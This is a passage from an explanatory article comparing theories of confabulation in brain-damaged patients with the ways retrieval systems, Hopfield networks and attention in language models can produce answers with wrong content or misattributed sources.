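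The 2012 study used the same kind of questions and found that patients who answered them also gave more momentary confabulations. Gap-filling therefore seems to contribute to false answers in conversation, but there is much weaker evidence that it leads people to act on their confabulations, for example by packing suitcases.

Schnider and colleagues also asked whether confabulating patients have a gap in memory at all. All 16 patients failed at recalling a word list after a delay. But recall requires searching memory, and a person can fail to find material that is still stored. Some of the spontaneous confabulators scored within the normal range when they only had to recognise pictures or made-up words seen a few minutes before. The researchers concluded that confabulating patients "need not have a 'gap in memory'".

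Patients in this group who recalled more of the list after a delay also produced more provoked confabulations, or false words, with a correlation of 0.76. Healthy people recall far more and produce hardly any false words, so good memory cannot be the cause. Schnider and colleagues suggest that some amnesic patients search a damaged memory more widely than others, and so recover more right words and more wrong ones.

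### Three theories

If patients often have the real memories, why do they misapply them? Most of the experiments test three theories, which are easiest to compare using a single case, the mother with her suitcase.

| Theory | What goes wrong | Why she went to feed her son |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal | The brain does not hold back memories that have no bearing on the present | A memory from thirty years ago felt like part of that morning |
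| Source monitoring | The patient misjudges a memory's origin: when it dates from, or whether it was an event or only a thought | She took an old memory, or a passing thought about her son, for current knowledge |
| Strategic retrieval | The patient searches memory badly and does not check the result | The idea came to mind, and she did not test it against his age or her own |

The theories overlap. The time of an event is part of its source, so the temporal theory can look like a narrow version of source monitoring, and strategic retrieval includes checking a memory's source. But each theory makes a prediction that the others do not. Source monitoring predicts that patients will also confuse what they heard with what they imagined. Strategic retrieval predicts that they will make mistakes about general knowledge, such as the plot of a fairy tale, which has no date in their own lives. Schnider's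 version of the temporal theory predicts neither, but it does predict a particular pattern of errors on a test he designed.

### Schnider's repeated recognition task

In the first run of the test, patients see a series of 120 line drawings for two seconds each. Eight drawings recur, and the rest appear once. Patients say whether each drawing has already appeared in this run. Any drawing that looks familiar must be a repeat, so the run measures whether patients can store and recognise pictures. A perfect score is 40 hits, one for each repeat, and no false alarms.

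An hour later the patient does the task again with the same drawings. This time eight different ones repeat, and those that repeated before appear only once. The examiner tells the patient to forget the first run and to say yes only to drawings that repeat during the second. Every drawing now looks familiar, so familiarity alone can't identify the repeats. The patient has to sense whether a drawing is familiar from the last few minutes or from an hour ago.

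The score is the rise in false alarms relative to hits:

(false alarms in run 2 ÷ hits in run 2) − (false alarms in run 1 ÷ hits in run 1)

Dividing false alarms by hits adjusts for patients who recognise little and for those who tend to say yes. A hypothetical patient with 36 hits and 4 false alarms in the first run, then 30 hits and 15 false alarms in the second, scores 15/30 − 4/36 ≈ 0.39. A patient who has the same ratio in both runs scores zero.

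All five spontaneous confabulators who took the test scored higher than every other amnesic patient and every healthy volunteer. The sixth had left before Schnider devised it. The other amnesic patients did no worse than healthy people on this test, although they did as poorly as the confabulators on standard memory tests. The score was unrelated to provoked confabulation. Complete separation of two patient groups is rare in this field, even with groups this small, and is the main reason the theory has been so influential.

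High scores could have arisen because the patients stored the new run so faintly that the old one dominated, or because they failed to suppress the old one. In 1999 Schnider and Radek Ptak compared six spontaneous confabulators with twelve other amnesic patients over four runs. Faint storage should have made patients miss repeats within a run, whereas a failure of suppression should have made false alarms build up from run to run. The results favoured a failure of suppression. Relias Media's *A Mechanism of Confabulation Revealed*, a commentary for clinicians, inferred that patients who confabulate may be activating too many memories rather than too few.

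Schnider's group then followed eight patients over five years. Performance on the second run returned to normal in the patients who stopped confabulating but not in those who continued. No other test of memory or planning tracked recovery as reliably. This is better evidence than a single comparison between groups because each patient serves as their own control, though a third process could still have recovered at the same time.

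Schnider calls the process "reality filtering". Based on brain recordings from healthy people, Nahum and colleagues place it 200 to 300 milliseconds after a memory comes to mind, before the person has consciously recognised what the memory is. They connect it with extinction, the basic form of learning in which an animal or person discovers that something they expected no longer happens. In the 2012 study, the patients who acted on their confabulations failed a test of extinction as well as the repeated recognition task.

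On this theory, the mother never asks where her memory came from, because it has already passed the filter and feels like the present. Schnider accepts that such patients often do badly on tests of source memory, but he thinks this may accompany the disorder without causing it. He adds that trouble telling real events from imagined ones would hardly explain why people act on their stories with such conviction.

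### A wider failure of source monitoring

Turner, Cipolotti and Shallice (2010) tested that theory directly in *Spontaneous confabulation, temporal context confusion and reality monitoring*. They studied three spontaneous confabulators, all with ruptured aneurysms on the anterior communicating artery. They first gave the patients Schnider's task and got the same result he had, so the dispute is about what the result means.

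In their next test, the researchers asked about time directly. They showed patients sequences of pictures, then asked which pictures they recognised and which sequence each had come from. The patients recognised the pictures about as well as healthy people did, but remembered very little about their source. They chose the right sequence for 19 of 35 pictures, 17 of 33, and 18 of 34. That is 53% overall, close to the 50% expected from guessing between two sequences, while healthy people were right about 87% of the time. If people either remember the sequence or guess, the patients remembered it for about 6% of the pictures and the healthy volunteers for about 74%.

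The patients in Turner and colleagues' study seemed to lack information about time altogether. If earlier memories were intruding into the present, as Schnider holds, the patients should mainly have mistaken old pictures for recent ones, but the study did not find this pattern.

The remaining test measured reality monitoring. The patients heard some words and imagined others, and later had to say which were which. They often said they had heard words they had only imagined. Temporal confusion cannot explain this, because a mistake about when a word occurred would not make an imagined word seem heard. Non-confabulating patients with the same kind of aneurysm did not show this tendency. Turner and colleagues concluded that the impairment affects source monitoring in general, including judgments about time.

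The comparison with those other aneurysm patients makes the results for imagined words more informative than those for picture sequences. Many amnesic patients who never confabulate also fail when asked directly about the order of events, and so do some people with frontal damage and no obvious memory problem, so chance scores on such a test cannot by themselves explain a false account.

The confabulating patients did far better on a short version of the task with heard and imagined words, so they had understood the instructions and could still tell hearing from imagining when they had little to remember. Their errors may depend on how much they have to remember as well as on faulty judgement. With only three patients, it is hard to say how much each factor contributes.

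### Searching and checking

The psychologist Morris Moscovitch has argued for a different explanation, based partly on an interview with a patient called HW. HW was 61 and had widespread frontal damage after surgeons clipped an aneurysm on his anterior communicating artery. When asked how long he had been married, he said about four months. He said he had four children, then laughed and added that this was not bad for four months. He said the eldest was 32, and then explained that he and his wife had adopted them. The interviewer asked whether his account sounded strange, and HW thought it did, a little. When told that his records showed a marriage of over thirty years, HW did not find that any more reasonable, and said he still believed he had been married for four months.

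Moscovitch, in *Confabulation*, separates HW's original error from his later attempts to explain it. HW first said "four months" as an honest answer to a simple question. He then noticed that this conflicted with having grown children, and said they were adopted to reconcile the two. Gap-filling explains these secondary confabulations quite well, but not why he said four months in the first place.

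To account for that, Moscovitch distinguishes two ways of recovering a memory. In associative retrieval, a cue brings the memory back automatically, as when a song reminds someone of a particular summer. Strategic retrieval takes over when the cue is not enough. The person works out where to look and uses general knowledge to narrow the search and find a better cue. They then check whether the memory they recover answers the question and fits with everything else they know, and search again if it does not. Someone who had briefly thought "four months" would remember the age of their eldest child and discard the answer. HW knew his children's ages almost exactly, but he used them only to build a further story, not to correct his answer.

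According to Moscovitch, confabulation occurs when a poor search returns the wrong memory and the check on it also fails. If the search returns nothing and the patient does not try again, the result is an omission, which he says is these patients' most common error. The confabulated stories usually come from real material. For example, HW once took Moscovitch for an insurance salesman after the two had talked about a friend who sold insurance.

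Moscovitch had earlier described confabulation as source amnesia magnified to cover a lifetime. He later came to see source loss as a symptom of the deeper failure to search and check memories. One of his reasons is that some confabulations are complete inventions, which mixing up the dates of real events could not produce. Another is that patients also confabulate about history, geography and fairy tales.

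Gilboa and colleagues (2006), in *Mechanisms of spontaneous confabulations*, tested the theory in three experiments. They compared four confabulating patients with 16 healthy people and with eight patients who had survived the same kind of aneurysm but did not confabulate. The confabulating patients added more false details when retelling fairy tales and Bible stories. They also accepted obviously implausible false test items, or lures, with high confidence. Because the eight other patients had survived the same kind of aneurysm, the aneurysm alone cannot explain the difference.

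The fairy tale errors are hard to explain with the temporal theory, because a patient who adds a false episode to a well-known tale has not confused when something happened. They are also hard to explain as source monitoring failures, unless the patient mixed in an episode from another story. The implausible lures are the best evidence for a failure of checking, since a quick check against general knowledge should have been enough to reject them.

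But confabulating patients don't always make errors in general knowledge. Kopelman gave Patient C a set of questions that separates confabulations about a patient's own life from those about public facts. C confabulated heavily about his life, his whereabouts and the date, but no more than usual about public facts. An earlier patient of Kopelman's had confabulated about all of these. Moscovitch's theory is consistent with this difference, because answering a direct question about a famous person may need little searching of memory, whereas retelling a long story needs a lot. Testing that explanation would require varying only the amount of searching, which none of these studies did.

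Schnider and colleagues object that tests of planning and self-control did not distinguish spontaneous confabulators from other patients with equally severe amnesia. Moscovitch had answered earlier findings of this kind by arguing that standard tests detect damage to the outer side of the frontal lobes but can miss damage to the inner underside, where he expects the fault to lie. That answer works less well for a patient from Schnider's group who confabulated but passed tests of monitoring itself. If those tests measured the right ability, confabulation can occur without failed checking.

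### Evidence against source failure as the cause

One of the most damaging results for the source monitoring theory comes from a 1997 study led by Marcia Johnson, who helped develop the theory to explain source errors in healthy people. She, O'Connor and Cantor compared a patient who confabulated after frontal damage with patients who had frontal damage but did not confabulate. Nahum and colleagues report that he did no worse than they did on tests of source memory. Johnson's team counted a source deficit among his problems, so the comparison patients presumably had one too. The team proposed that confabulation needs a combination of trouble retrieving personal memories, poor source monitoring, and a lively tendency to imagine.

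In *Awareness and confabulation*, Shanks, McGeown and colleagues describe a more difficult case. HF, a 74-year-old retired businessman, was in the early stages of what was probably Alzheimer's disease. He said that he could teleport, that his son-in-law communicated by telepathy, and that hijackers had forced his plane down in Moscow, where soldiers took him to the Kremlin to meet President Putin. He constantly felt that he had lived through present events before.

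The researchers showed him two lists of twelve words and later asked which words he recognised and which list each had come from. He recognised fewer words than five healthy men of similar age, and he wrongly accepted more new ones. He was slightly better than they were at saying which list the words he did recognise had come from. On a four-run version of Schnider's task he performed much like them, apart from missing more repeats in the second run. According to the temporal and source theories, he should not have been confabulating.

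Both theories can be defended against HF's case. Schnider's theory applies to patients who act on their confabulations, and HF's family had seen no behaviour that followed from his beliefs, so the theory doesn't cover him. Defenders of the source monitoring theory can argue that two lists of words are a poor model of the memories of a life. Shanks and colleagues tried a more realistic test, using eighty short sentences about events from HF's own past, the news and science fiction books he had read, along with invented events. His source judgements about his own life were normal. But he treated a fifth of the invented events and book episodes as real, attributing them to himself, someone he knew or somebody else. Because the sentences were about his life, healthy volunteers couldn't take the same test, so nobody can say how far from normal a fifth is.

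Shanks and colleagues conclude that no existing theory explains his case and propose a more basic disorder of awareness. Such a disorder would explain both his stories and his feeling of having lived through everything before. But the proposal is vaguer than the theories it would replace, because it does not identify a step that fails.

HF's journey to the Kremlin at least began with a real flight home from a holiday. Other confabulations have no such basis in a real event. One patient in the clinical literature spoke of a woman with a bee's head. The only patient with fantastic confabulations in the 2012 study said that armed soldiers had landed a helicopter in his garden to kill him because he was a spy. Neither scene was ever real, so neither patient can have simply put a real event in the wrong year. Source monitoring could still explain these accounts if the patient once imagined, dreamed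 or watched the scene and now takes it for an experience. That is possible, and for some of the content produced by HF, who read science fiction, it is even likely. But without independent evidence of the earlier dream or film, this explanation could fit any content. It also doesn't explain why the patient produced such a scene at all. The man who described the helicopter had severe and widespread problems with memory and planning, which may be enough to make him accept almost anything as a memory.

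### Where the damage lies

Brain scans have narrowed down which damage causes confabulation, but they haven't settled the question. The areas most often damaged are the orbitofrontal cortex (the underside of the frontal lobes, just above the eyes), the neighbouring inner surface of the lobes, and the basal forebrain behind them. Damage to connected parts can have the same effect. One of Schnider's six spontaneous confabulators had a small stroke well away from the cortex that cut the link between the orbitofrontal region and a relay station deep in the brain.

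The same damage often produces no confabulation. In the 1996 study, two patients who did not confabulate spontaneously had orbitofrontal or basal forebrain lesions after the same kind of aneurysm as Patient 1. At least three patients in the 2012 study had orbitofrontal damage but did not act on false beliefs. Kopelman mentions Patient E, who did not confabulate even though strokes had destroyed large parts of the inner frontal cortex on both sides. HF did confabulate, but had only mild general shrinkage of the brain, most marked in the right hippocampus, which is essential to memory. Frontal damage alone does not easily explain either case. Psychiatric Times' *Confabulation* reports that several investigators have questioned whether frontal damage is essential, and that others responded with a "dual-lesion" hypothesis in which confabulation requires both frontal damage and amnesia.

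The location of the damage also doesn't show which theory is right. Supporters of reality filtering, source monitoring and the checking of memories all say that their proposed process depends on the frontal lobes, and damage from a burst artery isn't confined to the areas involved in just one of these processes.

### What the small samples support

Work since 2020 has not settled the dispute. *Confabulations in Cases of Dementia* (2020) presents both the temporal and strategic retrieval theories, associating the temporal theory mainly with spontaneous confabulation and the strategic retrieval theory mainly with provoked confabulation. *False Memory in Alzheimer's Disease*, a review from the same year, finds no consensus on what causes confabulation, or even on how to define and classify it. Kopelman's 2023 report attributes Patient C's confabulation to the striking loss of tissue in his frontal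 lobes, but does not determine which mental process that loss disabled.

The decisive experiments rest on five confabulating patients in Schnider's first study, three in Turner's and four in Gilboa's. Groups this small can show that something is possible. One patient who confabulates with normal storage proves that confabulation does not require impaired storage, and one who confabulates with normal scores on source tests proves that it does not require low scores. But such small groups cannot reliably show how common a pattern is or rule out a weak relation.

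Within those limits, source failure is one route to confabulation. Turner's patients remembered the pictures but not their sequence, and they mistook imagined words for real ones. Patient 16 filled her word lists with words from other tests. But source failure leaves HF and the most fantastic stories largely unexplained, so it is not the only route. It is also not always sufficient, since Johnson's comparison patients apparently had the same trouble with sources and did not confabulate. Some further check on what came to mind, or less inclination to imagine, seems to have protected them, but studies this small cannot yet show which.

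## What retrieval can and cannot guarantee in theory

The mother who packed her suitcase had a real memory of a small boy but applied it to the wrong morning. Researchers can inspect every step a machine takes from the stored record to the answer, which they cannot do with a patient's recall, so they can work out which steps can introduce this kind of error.

### Three assertions in one answer

When a memory-based system answers a question, it states some content, attributes it to a source, and presents it as relevant to the question. The attribution may be explicit, as in a citation, or implied by a phrase such as "according to your records". A search step guarantees at most that the content is in the store. It doesn't guarantee that a record's source label is correct or that the record is relevant to the question. If a language model then writes a new sentence, the guarantee covers only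 the records the model received, and the sentence may differ from them.

A store with two true records is enough to show this:

1. Anna met Ben on Monday.
2. Carla met David on Tuesday.

A user asks whom Anna met on Tuesday. The right reply is that the records do not show it. A simple search counts how many of the question's informative words, "Anna", "met" and "Tuesday", appear in each record. Record 1 contains "Anna" and "met", and record 2 contains "met" and "Tuesday", so each scores two out of three. A search for the best match returns one of them, depending on how it breaks the tie, and a search for the best two returns both. Either search would return a meeting even for a question about the price of cheese, where both records score zero, because a ranked list always has a first item.

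A model that receives both records may write "Anna met David on Tuesday". Every word of that sentence is in the retrieved text, so a check for the names and the day would pass it. But "Anna" comes from one record and the rest from the other, and no record supports the combination. Even if Anna did meet David on Tuesday, the answer would misreport its source, because it presents the meeting as recorded when no record contains it.

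The example shows only that retrieval leaves this mistake possible, not that a model will make it. Mohamed's argument that a good memory can detect when information is missing therefore needs a further step that rejects bad matches. A good model will often read the two records and respond that neither answers the question. The next section describes experiments on how often models fail to do this.

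### Why a rejection threshold is not enough

The system could also use a threshold and give no answer when the best match scores too low. Requiring all three words to match would reject the question about Anna's Tuesday and accept the same question about her Monday. But it would also reject "Who saw Anna at the start of the week?", because that question shares only one word with record 1, which contains the answer.

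Embeddings work better for such paraphrases, but they also give high scores to records that are merely on the same subject. In *Attention Is Not Retention*, Zahn, Beton and Chana (2026) tried a fixed threshold of 0.75 on cosine similarity, which measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction and has a maximum of 1. Correct matches often scored below the threshold, so the system did not use facts it had stored. Zahn et al. attribute this to crowding in the store, but that is doubtful because adding records does not change the similarity between a question and an existing record. A simpler explanation is that the scores of correct matches vary with wording, so no single threshold suits them all.

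Barman, Starenky and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Meaning*, proved a more general limit. It concerns memories that decide whether an item is familiar by comparing a similarity score with a threshold. Suppose that two stored items score 0.80 and 0.90 against some query, and that the embedding of a lure, an item nobody stored, lies exactly halfway between theirs. The score is an inner product, which multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results, so the lure scores 0.85. In general, if a lure **c** is a weighted average of stored items, **c** = *a*₁**x**₁ + … + *a*ₖ**x**ₖ, then its score is the same weighted average of their scores:

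**w** · **c** = *a*₁(**w** · **x**₁) + … + *a*ₖ(**w** · **x**ₖ)

An average cannot be lower than the smallest number in it, so any threshold that accepts all of these stored items also accepts the lure. A lure that is only close to the average is also accepted if the stored items exceed the threshold by more than the lure's distance from the average.

Barman and colleagues tested this on 24 published word lists, each of which omits its theme word, such as *sleep*. They set the threshold so that the system accepted no unrelated words, and it still accepted 14 of the 24 theme words (58.3%). The other ten do not contradict the theorem, which applies only when the threshold is low enough to accept every listed word by a margin. An earlier paper from the same team, *The Geometry of Forgetting* (2026), compares this rate with a human rate of about 55% and infers that false memories arise from the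 geometry of meaning itself. The two rates are probably this close partly by luck. When Barman and colleagues used a different embedding model and searched a network of linked items, the rate was only 20.8%.

A vector database, which stores records with their embeddings, still cannot return a record that nobody stored, because it ranks only what it holds. The theorem matters when a system uses similarity to decide whether something is in the store, for example when an automatic checker approves a model's draft if it is close enough to the retrieved records. "Anna met David on Tuesday" is close to both records, so such a checker could easily approve it.

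The theorem also does not apply to systems that can consult an exact record. A language model with the word list in its context window accepted none of the theme words. A keyword search also accepted none, but it agreed with search by meaning on only 15.5% of queries. Most document systems keep the original text and could consult it, so a developer can avoid the theorem's limits by comparing the answer with that text, even though the team calls the result a "No-Escape Theorem". The team declares a financial interest in a company called Dynamis Labs.

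### Memories that produce states nobody stored

Some memory models can go further and produce an item that was never in the store, even though they contain nothing except the stored items. The standard example is the network that the physicist John Hopfield published in 1982. It has *N* units, each set to +1 or −1, and a memory is a pattern of settings for all the units. To store patterns *a*, *b*, *c* and so on, the designer gives each pair of different units *i* and *j* a connection weight:

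*w*ᵢⱼ = (*a*ᵢ*a*ⱼ + *b*ᵢ*b*ⱼ + *c*ᵢ*c*ⱼ + …) / *N*

If two units have the same sign in most of the patterns, the weight between them is positive, and if they usually differ, it is negative. Every pattern contributes to every weight, so no weight contains a readable copy of any pattern. To recall a pattern, the user sets the units to a damaged or partial version of it. The network then updates one unit at a time, setting each to the sign of the weighted sum of the others.

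That total has a simple form. Define the overlap *m*ₐ between the current state and pattern *a* as the share of units on which they agree minus the share on which they differ. It is 1 for identical patterns and about 0 for unrelated ones. Substituting the weight rule into the sum gives unit *i* a total input of approximately

*h*ᵢ = *m*ₐ*a*ᵢ + *m*_b *b*ᵢ + *m*_c *c*ᵢ + …

If the network is in pattern *a*, then *m*ₐ is 1 and the other overlaps are near 0. Each unit's input is then about *a*ᵢ, its current setting, so no unit changes and the stored pattern is stable.

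Now put the network in a state that nobody stored, in which each unit takes the sign that most of the three patterns *a*, *b* and *c* have at that unit. If the patterns are random, these four cases are equally likely, along with four more that have all the signs reversed:

| *a*ᵢ | *b*ᵢ | *c*ᵢ | Majority sign | Total input to the unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| + | + | + | + | +1.5 |
| + | + | − | + | +0.5 |
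| + | − | + | + | +0.5 |
| − | + | + | + | +0.5 |

Pattern *a* agrees with the majority in three of the four rows, so its overlap with the mixture is 3/4 − 1/4 = 0.5. The same holds for *b* and *c*. The total input is therefore 0.5 × (*a*ᵢ + *b*ᵢ + *c*ᵢ), as shown in the last column. This input has the same sign as the majority in every row, so no unit changes, and the network stays in a pattern that differs from each of the three stored patterns at a quarter of the units.

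Other stored patterns add noise, but too little to matter when there are few of them. In a network of 1,000 units that holds ten patterns, the remaining seven add a random term with a standard deviation of about 0.08, and the term would have to exceed 0.5 to flip a unit.

Dehghani (2026), in *Memory as an Energy Landscape*, compares the energies of the two kinds of state. A stored pattern has an energy of −*N*/2 and the mixture has −3*N*/8, so the mixture is a shallower energy minimum. A cue close to one pattern will normally lead to that pattern, while a cue that resembles all three about equally can lead to the mixture. Because no update can raise the energy, the network is guaranteed to settle, but not necessarily into a stored memory.

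Physicists had known about these mixtures since the 1980s, mostly from simulations and non-rigorous calculations. Gayrard (2025) proved in *Mixed memories in Hopfield networks* that they are stable in the original model and in two later versions with much greater capacity, as long as the number of patterns is small enough for the size of the network. The number of three-pattern mixtures grows with the cube of the number of stored patterns. Ten patterns form 120 groups of three, so false memories can easily outnumber real ones.

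A different network design can remove these mixtures. *Statistical mechanics of vector Hopfield network near and above saturation* (2025) describes networks whose units are arrows in several dimensions instead of plus or minus signs. Simulations that began in a mixture of three patterns always ended in one of the three. *Dense auto-hetero associative memories applied to noisy communication channels* (2026) adds connections that push parts of the network toward different states, which generally makes the mixtures less stable. Not all unstored states are harmful. *Classifying States of the Hopfield Network with Improved Accuracy, Generalization, and Interpretability* (2025) notes that some act as prototypes, single states that capture what many related memories have in common. The theme word *sleep* is related to its list in much the same way.

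Pham (2026), in *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models*, found similar states in diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture step by step. Models trained on few pictures reproduced them, and models trained on many made new ones. Near the boundary between the two, some outputs matched no training picture, but the model repeatedly produced near-copies of them, as if it had memorised them. In a small demonstration with training points on a circle, a model trained on two points only reproduced them, while one trained on a thousand generated the whole circle. With about nine points, the model had stable states that were not in the data.

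These results show that a memory given only true items can still return false ones. But they come from memories that store all their items in the same weights. A document archive keeps each record in its own row, so its search step cannot return a majority vote of three letters. Any mixing in a RAG system has to happen later, when the language model processes the search results.

### Attention as retrieval

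Language models read their context window through a mechanism called attention. For each piece of text, the model holds a key, which the mechanism uses for matching, and a value, which it passes on. The mechanism compares a query with all the keys, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and returns the weighted average of the values. Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues (2020), in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need*, showed that this is the same calculation as one update of a modern Hopfield network:

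new state = **X** softmax(β**X**ᵀ**s**)

Here **s** is the current state, or query, and the columns of **X** are the stored patterns. Softmax raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum. A larger β gives the best match more weight.

For example, one such lookup might have to find whom Anna met on Tuesday. Record 1 has the key (1, 0), for "Anna", and record 2 has the key (0, 1), for "Tuesday". The query contains both, so it is (1, 1), and each record scores 1. The weights are then ½ and ½ whatever the value of β, and the lookup returns half of "Ben" plus half of "David", a mixture that neither record contains. If one record's score is higher by *d*, its weight is 1/(1 + *e*^(−β*d*)). With β at 8, that weight is 98% when *d* is 0.5, but only 69% when *d* is 0.1.

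Ramsauer and colleagues found that, in general, retrieval is clean when a pattern is well separated, meaning that it matches itself much better than it matches any other pattern. The error shrinks exponentially as the separation grows. If several patterns resemble one another, the network can instead settle near their average, even if the cue is an exact copy of one of them. For example, this could happen with two suppliers' letters about the same part that differ only in the name and the price.

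Weak separation becomes more damaging as the store grows. Zahn and colleagues compared a modern Hopfield network with an ordinary nearest-embedding search. With β at 8, the network found the right fact for 97% of queries when it held 100 facts, 10.5% at 1,000 and none at 5,000, where the ordinary search still found it for 67%. They say that the network superimposes its patterns in shared parameters, but the modern version keeps each pattern as a separate column of **X**. Averaging across the stored patterns explains the collapse better. If the right fact scores 0.7 and 4,999 others score 0.1 each, the right one gets about 2% of the weight. A larger β would concentrate the weight on the best match and bring the network closer to the ordinary search.

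This result does not transfer directly to a whole language model, which performs more than one lookup. Dehghani notes that the equation holds exactly only when keys and values are both the stored patterns, whereas language models learn separate ones. They also run many lookups side by side and in successive layers, so one lookup can find Anna's meetings while another checks the day. They do not repeat one update until it settles. *Stochastic Attention via Langevin Dynamics on the Modern Hopfield Energy* (2026) likewise equates a single attention step with a single Hopfield update. The theory thus identifies a place where two records can blend, but it cannot predict how often a trained model fails to separate them.

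The user would not be able to recognize a blend from the text, either, because the model must output a single next word. It might print "David" even if "Ben" had scored just as well, and the sentence would not show the tie.

Some newer models combine attention with a recurrent state, a fixed-size summary that the model updates as it reads. In *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) let a model read a text, deleted one of these two parts, and then asked a question. With attention alone, the two models they studied most closely kept 64% to 98% of their full accuracy at looking up items, while with the recurrent state alone they scored zero.

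They also gave four models lists of related words without the theme word. The intact models never accepted the theme word as having been on the list. With only the recurrent state, they accepted it for 45% to 99% of the lists, but accepted unrelated words at most 18% of the time. The recurrent state also recombined parts of words. After a list with *sunflower* and *moonlight*, one model accepted *sunlight* in 32% of cases, compared with 18% or 5% when only one half of the word had appeared. The state retained the parts but not the links between them, as with "Anna" and "Tuesday" in the false answer.

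Deleting half of a model's memory may itself cause errors. One of the four models, left with only attention, accepted more than half of all absent words, related or not. The contrast in the other three still suggests that a model does better when it can go back to separate items than when it has only a compressed summary.

### Recall as pattern completion

Schacter and colleagues describe human recall in similar terms. The features of an experience are stored across the brain, and a cue reactivates a few of them. Activation then spreads to the rest, which is called pattern completion. In the account they adopt, the hippocampus gives each episode its own index, a small set of cells linked to all the features of that episode. Similar episodes blur together when they share an index.

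A Hopfield network also completes patterns, returning a whole pattern when given part of one. This suggests how content can become separated from its context in either kind of memory. The question about Anna and Tuesday is a cue made from pieces of two episodes. Completion can fill the gap with Ben or with David, and the network doesn't mark which parts of the result came from storage and which from the cue.

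Schacter and colleagues add that the person must still do the reality monitoring, and then judge whether the memory belongs to the episode they were looking for. Pattern completion settles neither the source of an answer nor its relevance. The comparison with people is limited, though, because a computer can have a written record to check the result against, which a person doesn't have in their head.

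### The case for returning records verbatim

Developers can rule out swapped labels, blended records and invented sources at the answer stage by having a program find a record, print its text unchanged, and copy its identifier from the same row with ordinary code. The program can then output only record 1 with record 1's label or record 2 with record 2's label. It cannot output "Anna met David on Tuesday", because no part of it writes sentences. As long as the code works, this is guaranteed regardless of how well a model behaves.

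A language model can choose among the candidate records without weakening the guarantee, as long as it outputs only a record number and the code prints that record. The model may choose the wrong record, but it cannot attach Anna's name to Carla's meeting.

What remains are errors that exist before the program starts to copy, and errors in the choice of what to copy:

| Fault | Example | What the program prints |
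|---|---|---|
| Wrong content or label at writing | Hannah met Ben, and the clerk typed "Anna" | Record 1, with the clerk's mistake |
| Lost context | The original read "Carla wrongly believed that Anna met Ben on Monday", and the software that split the text kept the last five words | Record 1, which now states the opposite of what the writer meant |
| Stale item | A later record corrects the day to Wednesday | Record 1, if it matches the question better than the correction does |
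| Irrelevant match | The user asks whom Anna met on Tuesday | Record 2, about Carla |

Not all of these outputs are confabulations. Faithfully copying a clerk's mistake is an ordinary error. But if the system wrote the wrong label itself, as an agent can when it rewrites a conversation into notes, the system as a whole has given a false account of its source, even if it later copies the note exactly. Whether the irrelevant match is a confabulation depends on how the system presents it. The system makes a claim about Anna if it shows Carla's meeting under the heading "Answer", but not if it includes the meeting in a list of search results.

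The guarantee also limits what the program can do, because a program that only copies records cannot combine them. If a user asks whether Anna's meeting came before Carla's, it can only show both records and leave the user to compare them. Most products therefore pass the records to a language model, and the guarantee then covers the records displayed but not the sentence the model writes about them.

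Adler and Zehavi built a product that stores events verbatim with the sender and the time. It normally passes the ten best-ranked events to a language model. They took 357 questions that an early version had answered wrongly and gave the same model the whole conversation instead. The model then answered 92% of them correctly, so most of the errors had come from the choice of records. But it still got about 29 wrong, and no improvement in search could have fixed those. These are a vendor's figures for its own product, though some of them are unfavorable to it.

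### Facts with exact addresses

A stricter design is meant to remove the errors of choice as well. Zahn and colleagues store each fact as a subject, an attribute and a value, such as "France, capital, Paris". A hash function turns the subject and attribute into a fixed address, where the system stores the value and its source. A correction replaces the old value at that address, and the system keeps the old value in a dated history. Zahn and colleagues compare the hash function to the part of the hippocampus that keeps similar episodes apart.

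For the question about Anna, the system would look at the address for "Anna, person met on Tuesday" and find nothing there. It could then correctly report that it has no such record, without needing a similarity threshold. Of the designs considered here, only this one can detect a missing fact in the search step itself.

In tests on 16,309 facts from Wikipedia, lookup by exact address was right every time, because that is how a hash table works. Real users do not supply a subject and an attribute in the correct form, so this result is weak evidence of how well their questions would be answered. When the researchers asked in ordinary language and searched the same facts by embedding, the right fact came first only 45.7% of the time and was among the top five 77.6% of the time. In more than half of the cases, the first result was an intact fact with a correct label that did not answer the question.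 They used a small embedding model, and a better one would probably do better. Embedding search did worse on near-duplicates, finding the right one 28% of the time among 10,000 laboratory measurements of the form "The pH of wine_00001 is 3.210".

Exact addresses therefore move the difficulty to the step that turns language into an address. This step occurs when a fact is stored and again when a user asks about it. In most of their retrieval tests, Zahn and colleagues assumed that the facts had been stored correctly. When they tested three language models on storing facts, the models chose the expected attribute name for only 50% to 70% of the facts, writing "was_born_in", for instance, instead of "birth_place". A later lookup under the expected name would find nothing, so the user would be told that there is no record when there is one. Such an omission is much safer than a false account.

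The designer also has to decide how much an address should include. If it is only "Anna, met", a second meeting replaces the first, just as one supplier's offer replaced the other's under the key "part price". If it includes the day, the system keeps both meetings, but a correction that moves Monday's meeting to Wednesday is stored at a new address and leaves the old record in place. The system will then report, word for word and with the correct identifier, that Anna met Ben on Monday.

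## Controlled tests of whether language models can tell sources apart

In most products, a language model generates both the answer and its source attribution, so the accuracy of the attribution depends on the model.

### What a model has to go on

A language model receives its context window as one sequence of text. Markers show where the user's turn ends and the model's begins, and a RAG system usually puts a number or title above each document. The model predicts phrases like "as you told me" or "[2]" in the same way as the rest of the answer. The prediction can draw on the labels, a statement's position, its style, and how closely its wording matches the answer.

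Parametric knowledge has no such labels. Training on many pages that mention France makes "Paris" a likely continuation of "The capital of France is", but does not normally store which page contributed what. If the model also has a document about France in its context window, the training and the document can both make "Paris" likely, and the output does not show which of them influenced it.

A language model reading text in its context window has an advantage over a person recalling a memory, because the source labels are present and the model only has to use them. Researchers have tested whether models use these labels.

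### Who supplied the word

*Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard, 2026) adapts a test of reality monitoring from research on people. The model is given pairs of related words, drawn from 36 word lists of the kind that produce false memories of a theme word. In half of the pairs both words are present and the model copies the second, while in the other half the second word is blank and the model makes one up. Later, the model says whether the second word was "external" (supplied) or "internal" (its own), and rates its confidence from 1 to 6.

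The team tested six models with publicly downloadable weights, the adjustable numbers also called parameters. Four were versions of Google's Gemma 3 with 12 or 27 billion parameters. The other two were Meta's Llama 3.3, with 70 billion, and Llama 4, which is larger but uses only part of its network for each word.

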